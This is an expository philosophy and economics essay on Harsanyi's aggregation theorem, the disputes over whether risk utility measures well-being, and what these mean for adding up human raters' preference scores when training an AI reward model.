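Here $\varphi_i^{-1}$ undoes the rescaling. In the example it is the square root, so the social value is a sum of square roots. The same social ranking is therefore linear on one scale and non-linear on the other. Weymark concluded that the linearity has no significance of its own, because it depends entirely on using risk utilities, which he considered an arbitrary choice.

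Sen objects that risk utility may not measure what utilitarians care about. Fleurbaey and Mongin treat Weymark's objection as a second, related one. Weymark argues that the axioms of expected utility theory restrict only a person's preferences, so they give no reason to favour one numerical description of those preferences over another.

Weymark's freedom to rescale also extends to the social ranking, but a developer cannot use it there when choosing a reward. The training objective averages the reward over the policy's outputs, so rescaling the reward can change which policy is best. For example, an output with a reward of 2 beats an even chance of outputs with rewards of 0 and 3, which averages 1.5. If the developer squares the rewards, the gamble wins because it averages 4.5 and the sure output scores 4. The reward therefore has to be a risk utility for the social ranking. But training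 does not require a rater's well-being to be linear in that rater's risk utility.

If the square-root relation holds, the theorem is still informative because, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out, it ties how we treat inequality between people to how we treat risk within one life. The people in the example each prefer 4 units for certain to an even chance of 9 or none, and for the same reason the social ranking places 4 units each above 9 for one and none for the other. A social ranking can be neutral about inequality in well-being only if it is right for people to be neutral about risks to their own well-being.

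### Harsanyi's replies

In his 1975 paper, Harsanyi accuses his opponents of confusing utility with money. An extra thousand dollars usually matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, so it makes sense to discount large sums. A risk utility for money already contains this discount, and a formula that also discounts high utilities applies it twice. For the same reason, the value of a lottery should depend on the average of its utilities and not also on their spread. This argument works against non-linear formulas for risk utilities, but Sen had not proposed one. The square-root example discounts only once, when the square root converts well-being into risk utility. The sum then treats all risk utilities alike.

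In a 1977 reply that Greaves quotes at length, Harsanyi argued that if Sen accepted the axioms for individuals and for social policy, he would have to choose the policy with the highest weighted sum of risk utilities, exactly as a utilitarian would. Sen would merely be refusing to call those utilities welfare, and Harsanyi saw no point in this "camouflage operation". Harsanyi assumes that the quantity used to represent a person's interests in choosing policies is the only measure of welfare anyone needs. If so, Sen's refusal makes no difference to any decision. But a classical utilitarian who believes in an independent measure would choose differently, preferring 9 and 0 to 4 and 4. Harsanyi's terminology hides that disagreement, because both he and the classical utilitarian would claim to be maximising total welfare.

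Greaves suggests that Harsanyi and Sen failed to engage with each other because they held different views about measurement. Harsanyi may have been an operationalist, someone who thinks a quantity has meaning only if some procedure measures it. Choices between lotteries provide such a procedure for risk utility. Sen said in his imaginary conversation that he was willing to treat well-being as a basic notion that we know by introspection. Greaves rejects both views. Operationalism would make "mass" and "force" meaningless, because nobody can define either by a measurement that doesn't involve other theoretical terms. Relying on introspection can make an empty question look meaningful.

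Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that Harsanyi had a further defence, an analogy with probability, in case well-being cannot be compared between people at all. A rational person facing uncertainty has to act as if they assigned probabilities to the hypotheses, even without objective grounds for doing so. In the same way, someone whose social judgments satisfy the axioms has to act as if they compared people's utilities. The analogy explains why weights appear in the formula, but it doesn't make them measures of how much anyone gains. Two developers who act as if they made opposite comparisons can both satisfy the theorem's axioms.

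### Bernoulli's hypothesis and Broome's reply

The missing step in Harsanyi's argument is Bernoulli's hypothesis, the claim that one prospect is at least as good for a person as another exactly when its expected well-being is at least as high. If this is true, the square-root case is impossible, because expected well-being and expected risk utility rank prospects in the same order, and two scales related in this way can differ only in zero point and unit.

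The hypothesis seems implausible at first, because it implies that an even chance of doubling or losing all of one's well-being is as good as keeping what one has. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk argue for it indirectly. They assume that well-being is comparable between people, and that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level. Together with Harsanyi's premises, these assumptions imply that everyone's risk utility depends on well-being in the same way. For example, suppose Ana's risk utility is the square root of her well-being and Ben's equals his well-being. If 9 units for Ana and none for Ben is as good as the reverse, then 3 times Ana's weight equals 9 times Ben's, so her weight is three times his. The same comparison with 4 units requires her weight to be twice his, and no positive weights satisfy both conditions.

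Everyone must therefore have the same attitude to risk in well-being. The argument for neutrality is that it is the natural candidate because it is symmetrical. This is weak, because the impariality condition is satisfied just as well if everyone's risk utility is the square root of their well-being as if it is linear. For raters, the requirement of a shared attitude matters more. If their attitudes to risks to their own well-being differ, a developer who takes risk utilities directly from their choices cannot also treat equal levels of well-being impartially.

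John Broome replies in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that the quantity of a person's good gets its meaning from how we weigh benefits. When we judge that a benefit to one person counts for more than a benefit to another, we are judging that it is larger. The total of people's good then equals the general good because of what the quantities mean. Similarly, for risks within a single life, Bernoulli's hypothesis defines what it means for one gain to equal another, so Broome's reply does not depend on discovering that the hypothesis is true. If an even chance of a better or a worse outcome is exactly as good for someone as a middling outcome for certain, then the step up from the middling outcome is as large as the step down. Broome has compared this to a pair of scales, with the better and worse outcomes in one pan balancing two copies of the middling one in the other.

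The reply assumes that we had no prior measure of the size of benefits that could contradict the weighing. If that is right, the square-root example gives the wrong sizes for the loss and the gain. Anyone who thinks that 4 and 4 is better than 9 and 0 has judged that the second person gains more than the first loses, so the loss cannot be 5 units if the gain is 4. The correct sizes are the differences in risk utility, which are 1 for the loss and 2 for the gain.

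On Broome's account, a gain that matters more is a larger gain, so prioritarians cannot state their view that the second person's smaller gain matters more because that person has nothing. If their view makes sense, the size of a benefit and its importance are different things, and the reply fails.

Another problem is that the weights are not always unique. Cem could have a weight of 1 or 0 in the same social ranking, so the ranking alone does not determine how large his benefits are. Philosophers also disagree about whether the theorem involves comparisons between people. Broome thinks it presupposes them, and Richard Jeffrey claimed in 1971 that they can be derived from its social ranking. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk side with Jacob Nebel, who argued in 2022 that the theorem neither presupposes nor implies such comparisons. In their view, the theorem adds up moral values, which the weights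 connect to each person's own scale.

### Risse's appeal to measurement theory

Another reply disputes Weymark's claim that expected utility theory favours no particular scale. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, attributes one version to Broome and Mathias Risse. The most natural argument of this kind starts from the fact that lotteries can be mixed. A person's preferences over lotteries therefore have more structure than a bare ordering, and a good scale should reflect the mixing as well as the order. Risk utility does so in the simplest way, because the value of an even mixture of two lotteries is the midpoint of their values. Squared risk utility lacks this property. Similarly, we measure length on a scale where joining two rods end to end corresponds to adding their numbers, although a scale that multiplied the numbers would record the same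 facts.

Weymark concedes that Broome and Risse have identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen ignored. He denies that it gives a normatively compelling reason to treat utility as cardinal, that is, to treat differences on the scale as meaningful. The square-root example supports him. The people in it treat mixtures of lotteries exactly as the theory says, and their risk utilities represent this perfectly, but a classical utilitarian can say that the numbers understate the difference between 4 and 9 units of well-being. A scale that is convenient for lotteries may not be right for comparing one person's loss with another's gain.

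The same article finds that a further proposal by Broome relies on a strength-of-preference relation as well as expected utility theory. This relation compares how strongly someone prefers one outcome to a second with how strongly they prefer a third to a fourth. If people have such preferences, Sen has the independent information about welfare that he wanted. This information may agree with risk utility, but that would need a separate argument.

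### Greaves on the meaning of "well-being"

Greaves questions whether Sen's objection has any content. The objection assumes that "well-being" refers to a definite quantity, which may differ from risk utility. She doubts that the word was ever that precise. Before decision theory, people could say which of two lives was better for the person living it, but their usage of the word didn't determine exactly how much better.

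In her analogy, movers delivering boxes can tell which of two cubes is bigger. But the question of whether a cube twice as big needs a door twice as wide has no answer until someone decides whether "twice as big" refers to side length, face area or volume. A more serious example is the word "mass" in physics. Newton's followers believed that mass is independent of speed and that momentum is mass times velocity. According to special relativity, no single quantity satisfies both claims. Rest mass satisfies the first and relativistic mass the second, and the older usage did not determine which of the two "mass" meant. Textbook authors who now define mass as rest mass are making a vague term more precise, not changing the subject.

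On this view Harsanyi did the same for "well-being". He should have said that he would from then on measure it on the scale of risk utility, and then presented the theorem as showing that weighted utilitarianism, in this sense, is true if the premises are. Sen asked for proof that risk utility really is well-being, but on this view there is no definite quantity for risk utility to match. Greaves calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup".

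The argument requires that risk utility be one acceptable way to make "well-being" precise, and that the word not already mean some rival scale. In support of the first premise, Greaves argues that risk utility comes from rankings of how good lotteries are for a person, so it must have some connection with how much a change matters, whereas a count of brain states or a hormone level might have none. In support of the second, she finds few rival scales that do not simply transform risk utility. She describes her discussion of both premises as sketchy and somewhat inconclusive.

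Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a longer list of rivals. Each involves assumptions of its own.

| Way of measuring well-being | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|
| Trade off gains to different numbers of people | The good is already the sum of well-being |
| Trade off years spent in different states | Lifetime well-being is a sum over time, so extra years have no diminishing returns |
| Trade off different goods, such as pleasure and achievement | Each good contributes independently of the others |
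| Count just-noticeable steps in pleasure | Well-being is pleasure, and every noticeable step is equally large |
| Read off a physical quantity such as neuron firing rates | Well-being is pleasure, and a given physical change always matters equally |
| Rank changes between outcomes | People's rankings of changes are coherent enough to represent with numbers |

The last method causes the most trouble for Greaves, because it assumes almost nothing about what well-being consists of. To apply it to Ana, we look for an answer E such that moving from the refusal C to E would improve her situation exactly as much as moving from E to A. If her well-being is 0 with C and 1 with A, it is 0.5 with E. We also ask her what chance of A, with C otherwise, would be as good for her as getting E for certain. If she says 50 per cent, her risk utility matches her judgments about changes, at least for this answer.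 If she says 71 per cent, her risk utility is close to the square root of her well-being.

Greaves can reply that a confident answer to the question about changes doesn't prove that the question has a definite meaning. That reply is fair if Ana's answers vary with the wording, but if they are stable and coherent, it is harder to maintain that no independent scale exists. Greaves herself compares changes when she accepts that a hundred dollars improves the life of someone very poor more than that of someone already comfortable. The premise that nothing competes with risk utility therefore depends partly on how precisely people can make such comparisons.

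### Fleurbaey and Mongin's added assumptions

Fleurbaey and Mongin accept Sen's demand for an independent concept of utility and try to meet it. In 2002, Mongin had added an axiom requiring that people's comparisons of changes agree with their risk utilities. Fleurbaey and Mongin consider this question-begging because the axiom is hardly different from the conclusion. They instead look for assumptions that don't individually imply the conclusion.

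They begin with a classical utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total well-being. Each person's well-being must rank outcomes in the same order as that person's risk utility, but the two scales may otherwise differ. For example, one may be the square root of the other. They then add the crucial Assumption H, that the utilitarian ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that satisfies expected utility and Pareto indifference.

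Harsanyi's theorem now applies to the utilitarian ranking itself, so a weighted sum of risk utilities must put outcomes in the same order as total well-being does. Write $z_i$ for person $i$'s well-being and $f_i(z_i)$ for that person's weighted risk utility. There must then be an increasing function $f$ such that

$$f\Big(\sum_i z_i\Big) = \sum_i f_i(z_i).$$

Suppose one person gains a unit of well-being and another loses one. The total stays the same, so the left-hand side does too. On the right, the first person's gain in weighted risk utility must therefore offset the second person's loss. That loss doesn't depend on the first person's starting level, so the gain must be the same at every level. Risk utility is therefore linear in well-being, and any social ranking that satisfies Harsanyi's premises for the same people is a weighted sum of their well-being. The weights may still be unequal,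 which Fleurbaey and Mongin acknowledge as a weakness from a utilitarian standpoint.

The square-root example shows how much Assumption H contributes, because the assumption is false there. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two people gets 9 units of well-being, while the other gets none. Each person finds this toss exactly as good as 2.25 units for certain, so by Pareto indifference the toss is as good as an outcome in which both have 2.25 units, a total of 4.5. But a utilitarian is indifferent between the two possible results of the toss, since each has a total of 9, and expected utility theory then implies that the toss is as good as either result. The toss would therefore be as good as an outcome with a total of 4.5 and as good as one with a total of 9, which is impossible if outcomes are ranked by total well-being.

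The theorem therefore shows that Assumption H and the square-root relation are incompatible, given the technical conditions. Fleurbaey and Mongin think Assumption H should be kept. Harsanyi imposes expected utility and Pareto indifference on every social ranking, so he could hardly exempt the utilitarian one, and they know of no other utilitarian theorist who would defend an exemption. The only serious alternative, in their opinion, is to reject expected utility for society or the Pareto principle for lotteries, which means rejecting Harsanyi's premises as well.

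A prioritarian can also agree that every acceptable social ranking satisfies those premises, observe that ranking by total well-being does not, and conclude that utilitarianism is mistaken. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk draw this conclusion for any case in which risk utility is not linear in well-being. Assumption H rules out this argument by supposing that the utilitarian ranking satisfies Harsanyi's conditions. The result is useful against a utilitarian who doubts that risk utility is relevant to the doctrine. Fleurbaey and Mongin claim roughly this purpose for it, and do not claim to have justified utilitarianism.

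Greaves objects to the whole strategy. She argues that adding a symbol for true well-being to the formal framework does not give the term "well-being" a definite meaning, and that if the term has no definite meaning, the axioms that use it are uninterpreted mathematics.

The technical conditions also matter for AI training, because the main version of the theorem is about allocations of commodities, which can vary continuously, while a finite list of answers cannot. Suppose that the only possible outcomes give two people well-being of 9 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 0, and that each person's risk utility is the square root of their well-being. The outcomes' total well-being is then 9, 2 and 0, and their total risk utility is 3, 2 and 0. Both totals put the outcomes in the same order, so Assumption H is satisfied even though risk utility is not linear in well-being. A second version of the theorem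 allows such lists but has the utilitarian add up people's well-being from lotteries. Fleurbaey and Mongin doubt that the classical utilitarians would have been comfortable with this, because classical utilitarianism was not about risk.

### What remains disputed

Sen believes that we can judge, without thinking about gambles, how much better off one outcome makes someone than another. Broome and Greaves doubt that such judgments are definite enough to contradict risk utility. No theorem can settle this central disagreement, because anyone who states a theorem about well-being must already have decided what "well-being" refers to.

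Even if well-being can be judged independently of people's attitudes to risk, it is unclear what should happen when the two conflict. In the square-root example, Harsanyi and someone who dislikes inequality both choose 4 and 4, and only the classical utilitarian objects. If people enjoy risk, Harsanyi can be the one who disagrees with the other two. Suppose risk utility is the square of well-being, and compare 9 and 0 with 5 and 5. Harsanyi's sum is 81 for the unequal outcome and 50 for the equal one, although the equal one has more total well-being. Both people would rather toss a coin for the 9 units than have 5 for certain. Whether their willingness to take that risk for themselves also justifies giving one of them 9 and the other nothing, with no coin toss, is a moral question. Harsanyi's premises imply that it does. A classical utilitarian can reply that 10 units are better than 9 and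 that the Pareto principle should not apply to lotteries over well-being.

### What a developer could say about the reward

Suppose a developer has measured Ana's and Ben's risk utilities with lotteries, put them on a common scale and used the sum as the reward, so that A gets 1.4 and B gets 1.9. Everyone in the debate would agree that this reward satisfies strong Pareto for the two raters' own rankings of lotteries. They disagree about whether the developer can also claim that B produces more total well-being, or that the reward is utilitarian.

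Sen and Weymark would require further evidence for either claim. The developer could collect some by asking Ana and Ben to compare changes between answers. If well-being were the square of risk utility for both of them, with the same end points, the totals would be 1.16 for A and 1.81 for B. B would still come first, but its lead would grow from 0.5 to 0.65. With $\beta$ at 2, training would multiply B's odds against A by about 3.7 instead of 2.7. With other numbers the order could change, as it does for 9 and 0 against 4 and 4.

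Harsanyi would let the developer call the reward utilitarian without reservation, because for him the risk utilities are the raters' welfare. Broome would allow it too, but the developer would then have to defend the weights as judgments about whose benefits count for more. Defending them on the grounds that they maximise total good would be circular, because on Broome's account the weights help determine the total.

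Under Greaves's proposal, the developer could describe the reward as weighted utilitarian after stating that "well-being" means risk utility. Because that statement is a definition, it could not be evidence that users are happier or more satisfied. If the developer also tracks satisfaction on a separate scale, how that scale relates to the reward is an empirical question that Greaves's argument leaves open.

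Under stricter conditions, Fleurbaey and Mongin would let the developer make a stronger claim, that the reward is a weighted sum of well-being in the classical sense. The developer would have to accept that a ranking by total well-being should itself satisfy expected utility and Pareto indifference over lotteries, and the possible outputs would have to vary enough. An answer that every rater receives resembles what economists call a public good, and for outcomes consisting only of public goods, the main version of Fleurbaey and Mongin's theorem requires that the utilitarian regard no two people as alike. A pool with two raters of identical tastes would need the more general version in their appendix.

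All of these claims depend on the assumption that Ana's and Ben's rankings are about what is good for Ana and Ben. Ben preferred B because he was thinking of other readers, so even in Harsanyi's terminology the sum would not measure the two raters' own welfare.

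## Deciding what the raters' scores should measure

Ben's choice of B does not show why he chose it. If asked which answer he would want for his own headache, he might choose A, as Ana does, but he would choose B if asked which answer the model should give everybody. He would also choose B if his instructions told him to pick the answer less likely to harm a reader, even if he thought its extra paragraph too tedious to include. The training data would contain the same kind of record in each case, so the developer has to decide which question raters are answering before adding up their scores.

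Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish three things a rater's scores might measure. Welfare preferences concern only outcomes that affect the person's own welfare. All-things-considered preferences concern overall goodness, including social and moral considerations. Goodness-of-a-kind judgments concern how well something meets a particular standard, such as harmlessness or following instructions. They call whatever a training method collects "elicited preferences", which can be any of the three. They think Harsanyi's theorem applies most naturally to welfare preferences, whereas raters in RLHF mostly supply goodness-of-a-kind judgments.

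### Copyrighted stories and toxic text

Two cases from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues show what can go wrong. In the first, a developer asks users whether they would personally enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Adding up their answers with equal weights is reasonable if the aim is to serve users' immediate welfare, but it is a poor way to decide whether the model should write such stories, because the question left out the law and copyright owners' interests.

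The paper suggests giving copyright holders a veto, and offers two justifications. The first comes from T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which tests principles by whether anyone could reasonably reject them. On this justification, the veto is a real exception to Harsanyi's sum, because a weighted sum allows some small chance of infringement in return for a gain to users, however large a weight copyright holders get. The second is that everyone would favour the veto once they properly understood its benefits and drawbacks. In that case the sum may still apply, because the users' first answers were the wrong inputs.

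The second case concerns raters who judge whether text is toxic or harmful. Text may get a high average score for harmlessness because most of them fail to notice antisemitic tropes or sexually demeaning content. The raters haven't misreported their preferences, and the score doesn't measure anyone's welfare. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that giving raters equal weight here may be an epistemic injustice, a wrong done to people in their capacity as knowers. One remedy they propose is to choose raters from the people most affected by the harm, partly because those people tend to know more about it.

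Both cases involve the difference between a goal and a procedure for reaching it. Someone can accept total well-being as the goal and still reject averaging raters' scores as the procedure, just as a doctor can want the best for a patient without choosing the treatment by averaging the opinions of people in the waiting room. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that elicited preferences are usually just information about what we care about.

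Their other objections are less relevant to a reward model. They argue that maximising humanity's aggregate preferences would be computationally intractable and politically infeasible, but there they are arguing against a single powerful AI that plans for everyone. They would rather align each system with standards that the affected people negotiate. This would still leave judgments to combine, since people who agree on a rule against harmful advice can disagree about whether answer A breaks it.

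### Which preferences Harsanyi counted

Harsanyi did not intend his theorem to apply to every preference a person might express. In the notes to *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he separates a person's "subjective" preferences from the "ethical" preferences that the social ranking expresses. Someone may morally disapprove of an unequal distribution of income that benefits him, yet prefer it or even fight for it.

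In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, Harsanyi (1977) calls the two kinds personal and moral preferences, and states strong Pareto only for personal preferences. A rater who reports what the model should do for everyone, giving all interests the same weight, is therefore supplying her own version of the theorem's output rather than one of its inputs.

Personal preferences can be unselfish. Harsanyi says that most people's personal preferences give extra weight to themselves, their families and their friends, but are not completely selfish. In a later paper, *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he insists that altruistic desires are genuine. He says that parents who make sacrifices for their children mainly want the children to be happy, and that their own pleasure in helping is secondary. In his 1955 notes he goes further and classes even a person's ethically informed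 "values", in Kenneth Arrow's sense, as subjective preferences.

A second restriction is to count only informed preferences. In 1955 Harsanyi offered this as an option for readers who thought consumers too irrational, but by 1977 he had adopted it himself. He argued that social utility must depend on people's true preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a suitable state of mind. In his later example, Ron has pneumonia and asks for a medicine that does not work against it, but his informed preference is for the medicine that does. Harsanyi also excludes spurious preferences, such as a compulsion to wash one's hands or a taste someone affects because it is fashionable.

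In training, this means the developer has no reason to reward an answer that a rater likes because it recommends a useless remedy. But the developer must still work out what the rater would want if better informed, and Harsanyi concedes that nobody can observe this directly. Ng, an economist who discusses the proposal, urges caution because informed preferences are hard to discover and overriding actual ones may have bad side effects. Where these problems are minor, or people are ignorant enough, he thinks informed preferences or welfare should uncontroversially prevail, and he cites the wide support for fluoridating water.

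The third restriction excludes antisocial preferences, including sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even when they are fully informed. Harsanyi argues that utilitarian duties rest on goodwill towards other people, which cannot oblige anyone to help one person hurt another out of ill will. In his view, a malicious person still belongs to the moral community, but "not with his whole personality". Harsanyi notes that the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart took the opposite view. Harsanyi also admits that he has no general criterion for telling legitimate interests from illegitimate ones, and leaves the problem for another occasion.

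These restrictions make the theorem's conclusion more attractive, but they weaken one of the usual arguments for its premises. Suppose every rater prefers a cruel joke about an absent colleague to a kind one. If the developer removes malice from the raters' preferences, the reward can rank the kind joke higher. This may well be right, but the developer can then no longer claim that the reward never goes against what all the raters actually prefer.

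### Counting one person's good twice

Harsanyi's restrictions still allow ordinary benevolence, which can distort a sum of scores. Suppose two outputs, A and B, affect three new raters, Eva, Femi and Gita, whose well-being we can measure on a common scale. Femi cares about Gita, so she scores each output by adding Gita's well-being in full to her own.

| | Eva | Femi | Gita | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
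| Well-being under A | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Well-being under B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Reported score for A | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Reported score for B | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

A produces more well-being, but B has the higher total of reported scores because Gita's 2 units are counted in both her score and Femi's.

To see the general pattern, let $z_j$ be person $j$'s well-being and $c_{ij}$ the weight that rater $i$ gives it, with $c_{ii} = 1$. Rater $i$ then reports $s_i = \sum_j c_{ij} z_j$, and the total of the reports is

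$$\sum_i s_i = \sum_j \Big(\sum_i c_{ij}\Big) z_j.$$

Weighting the reports equally therefore weights each person's well-being by the total concern that the raters, including that person, have for it. Gita's well-being gets a weight of 2, and the others' get 1 each. The distortion arises because concern is uneven, so the sum favours people whom other raters care about. If all three counted one another's well-being in full, each would report 5 for A and 4 for B, and A would win by 15 to 12. Someone outside the pool, such as a user who has never rated anything, counts only to the extent that some rater cares about them.

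Malice lowers a person's weight in the same way that concern raises it. If Femi and Gita each subtract Eva's well-being from their own, Eva's weight in the total is 1 − 1 − 1, or −1, and the developer can raise the reward by making her worse off. Each rater's report still has a weight of 1, and strong Pareto still holds for the reports. Excluding antisocial preferences, as Harsanyi does, prevents this result but leaves Gita's double weight unchanged.

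Whether the double weight is a mistake depends on what the developer wants to add up. Ng (1990) distinguishes "preference welfarism", on which social value depends on people's preferences, from "welfare welfarism", on which it depends on their welfare. The correct total for B is 6 for a preference welfarist, because Femi cares what happens to Gita, and 4 for a welfare welfarist. The example assumes that Gita's good fortune does not improve Femi's own life, as when Femi acts from principle and gains nothing herself. If it did, the first two rows of the table should already include that improvement.

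Harsanyi calls his position preference utilitarianism and counts altruistic desires as genuine, which suggests that he would accept the total of 6. But he also defines moral preferences as those that give everyone's interests the same weight, and this total gives Gita's interests twice the weight of Eva's, so the two commitments conflict in this case. A developer who wants equal concern for well-being has to ask raters what would be good for them alone, or find out how much they care about one another and subtract it. A record of which answer each rater chose contains neither piece of information.

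### Raters as judges of a standard

A rater who applies a guideline on harmlessness is sometimes estimating a fact, and she is never reporting on her own good or on how much she cares about anyone else's. Suppose three raters judge whether an answer recommends a dangerous dose. One is a pharmacist, who gets such questions right 95 per cent of the time, and the other two are each right 60 per cent of the time. The pharmacist says the dose is dangerous and the others say it is safe.

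If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand and the raters err independently, the pharmacist's verdict makes the odds of danger 19 to 1, and each of the other verdicts divides those odds by 1.5. The final odds are about 8.4 to 1, so the probability of danger is about 89 per cent, even though a majority vote or an equal-weight average favours "safe". The right weights depend on how accurate the raters are, not on how much they have at stake.

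The two kinds of aggregation also treat duplicates differently. If the two less reliable raters both took their opinion from the same web page, their verdicts count as one piece of evidence, and the probability of danger rises to about 93 per cent. But when we add up welfare, two people with identical interests still count as two. A judge who knows nothing about a question should have no influence on the answer, whereas strong Pareto gives positive weight to everyone whose good is at stake.

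In other cases the rater is applying a rule. Whether a story copies too much of a protected work depends on what the rule says and who has the authority to interpret it. If raters disagree, the guideline may just be unclear, and the developer may do better to rewrite it than to average their scores.

The welfare reading of Harsanyi's theorem covers neither case, because the reason its Pareto principle is plausible does not apply to them. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe that principle as an expression of ethical individualism, the view that moral evaluation depends only on how things go for individuals, and not on what Harsanyi called "the separate interests of a superindividual state or of impersonal cultural values". On this view, if two prospects are equally good for everyone, neither can be better than the other. But two answers can be equally good for all the raters while one of them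 breaks the guideline. Harsanyi saw this difficulty in his 1955 paper, where he considered letting "preferences" mean those that people ought to have by a given ethical standard, and warned that this would deprive his postulates of most of their individualistic meaning.

Under strong Pareto, a developer who keeps the welfare reading cannot also honour a standard for its own sake. *Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* shows why with an example. If one person breaks a promise to another, their utilities are 50 and 10, and if the first person keeps it, they are 10 and 20. In a separate case with no promise, the same two people find an object. Their utilities are 49.9 and 10 if the first person gets it, and 10.1 and 20 if the second does. Strong Pareto ranks breaking the promise above giving the first person the object, and giving the second person the object above keeping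 the promise. Anyone who would give the object to the first person must therefore prefer breaking the promise to keeping it. A rule about copyright or harmful advice would likewise count only through its effects on people.

### The appeal to unanimous judges

A defender of the theorem can reply that its mathematics doesn't require the scores to measure welfare. If every judge thinks that one output meets the standard better than another, it would be odd not to give that output the higher reward. If the reward also follows the judges' unanimous rankings of lotteries over outputs, and the theorem's other premises hold, the reward is a weighted sum of the judges' scores.

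The reply is mathematically correct, but unanimity is a less secure premise for judges than for people whose own good is at stake. On Harsanyi's view, a person's own informed preferences are the final criterion of what is good for that person, so if everyone has an informed preference for the same option, none of them can be wrong that it is better for them. Judges can all be wrong about a dose, and a whole panel may miss an antisemitic trope.

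Judges can all agree on the wrong decision even when each reasons perfectly. Suppose releasing an answer is worth 1 if it is safe and −9 if it is dangerous, and withholding it is worth 0. Two judges start with even odds and see different, independent evidence, and each concludes that the answer is 80 per cent likely to be safe. For each of them, the expected value of releasing it is 0.8 − 1.8, or −1, so both would withhold it. But the two pieces of evidence together make the odds of safety 16 to 1, or about 94 per cent, which raises the expected value of releasing it to about 0.4. Releasing the answer is therefore the better decision, but no positively weighted sum of the judges' scores can select it, because both judges score it below withholding.

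The conflict disappears if the judges share their evidence first, because both then favour release. Harsanyi's requirement that preferences be informed plays the same role. But judges who start with the same odds, share all their evidence on a factual question and reason well will reach the same probability. Any weights that add up to 1 then give the same score, so applying the theorem makes no difference to the result.

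The reply is stronger when informed judges still disagree about what the standard requires. Ana and Ben might agree on how many readers with a headache have a serious illness, but disagree about whether an answer that omits the warning is harmful. If everyone the developer asked to interpret "harmful" ranks one answer above another, the developer needs a good reason to reverse that ranking. A weighted sum of the judges' scores is a natural way to respect such agreement, and its weights represent how much authority each judge has over the meaning of the standard. Harsanyi's argument for counting everyone's interests equally doesn't justify giving the judges equal authority.

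## Testing the expected-utility premise for raters and models

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that each rater ranks lotteries by expected utility and that the reward does too. This applies whether raters report their own welfare, everyone's welfare or their reading of a guideline. Preference datasets cannot show whether raters rank lotteries this way, because each record is a choice between two finished answers rather than between lotteries.

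### What pairwise choices measure

Aouad and colleagues use the standard model of a rater's choice between two answers, and they concede that their utilities cover only outcomes that are certain. In this model, the rater has a utility for each answer, random noise raises or lowers each utility, and the rater picks the answer with the higher total. If the noise is independent and has the same Gumbel distribution for every answer and rater, the model gives the Bradley–Terry formula. The size of the noise therefore sets the unit of the scores.

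Suppose a rater's scores for three answers are 0, 1 and 2. The rater picks the middle answer over the worst 73 per cent of the time, and the best over the middle one equally often. We can now offer a choice that the dataset does not contain, between the middle answer for certain and an even chance of the best or the worst. Three raters with these same scores might choose differently:

| | Worst | Middle | Best | Choice |
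|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of all three raters | 0 | 1 | 2 | |
| Risk utility of the first | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Indifferent |
| Risk utility of the second | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | Middle answer |
| Risk utility of the third | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | Gamble |

If the noise disturbed risk utility itself, by the same amount for every answer, the scores would have to be linear in risk utility, and only the first rater would be possible. But that is a further assumption about why people choose inconsistently, and comparing finished answers cannot test it.

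The premise that a rater's scores measure risk utility looks false in some ordinary cases. Suppose that 99 per cent of the time, a rater picks an answer without a spelling mistake over the same answer with one, which gives a score gap of about 4.6. The same rater picks a correct dose over a subtly wrong one only 73 per cent of the time, a gap of about 1, because the error is hard to see. Once told which dose is wrong, the rater would accept the spelling mistake to avoid even a small chance of the wrong dose. Risk utility measures how much the difference between two answers matters to the rater, whereas the scores measure how reliably the rater tells them apart.

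Choice frequencies can support a theorem like Harsanyi's if people also choose between lotteries. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* states a Pareto condition for this setting. If everyone is more than twice as likely to choose lottery x from a menu as lottery y, the planner must be at least twice as likely to choose x. The planner must also satisfy every other linear constraint on choice probabilities that everyone satisfies. The paper shows that this condition is equivalent to a local version of utilitarianism. When raters choose between two finished answers, their menus don't include the lotteries that the condition covers.

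### Questions about gambles

A developer could measure risk utility by asking for the indifference point that gave Ana's value of 0.9 for B, but most people find it easier to choose between options than to name a probability. Ana could instead choose between getting B for certain and a gamble with a 50 per cent chance of A and a 50 per cent chance of the refusal, C. If she picks B, the next question raises the chance of A to 75 per cent, and each later question halves the remaining range. Five choices locate her value to within about 3 percentage points if she makes no mistakes. For ten answers to one prompt, with the best and worst fixed at 1 and 0, each rater would need 40 choices to value the other eight.

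To measure Ben's attitude to risk, the question also has to describe a single conversation with one answer drawn at random. If it describes a model that gives A to 70 per cent of users and C to the rest, Ben may think about how the answers are shared out among users.

Some raters will have no risk utility to measure. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2016), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, note that researchers have documented violations of completeness and independence, and that continuity is hard to test. They illustrate a violation of independence with prospects, which are lotteries over one person's levels of well-being. Each of the prospects below has four equally likely levels.

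| Prospect | Levels of well-being | Average | Value to a cautious person |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Q | 5, 0, 1, 1 | 1.75 | 0.81 |
| R | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| S | 5, 0, 0, 0 | 1.25 | 0.31 |

The cautious person multiplies each successive unit of well-being by the square of the chance of reaching it. In Q the chance of reaching 1 is three quarters, so the first unit is worth 9/16. The chance of reaching 5 is one quarter, so the other four units are worth 1/16 each, and the total is 13/16. This person prefers P to Q but S to R. The two pairs differ only in their last two levels, which are 1 for both prospects in the first pair and 0 for both in the second, so independence requires anyone who prefers P to Q to prefer R to S as well.

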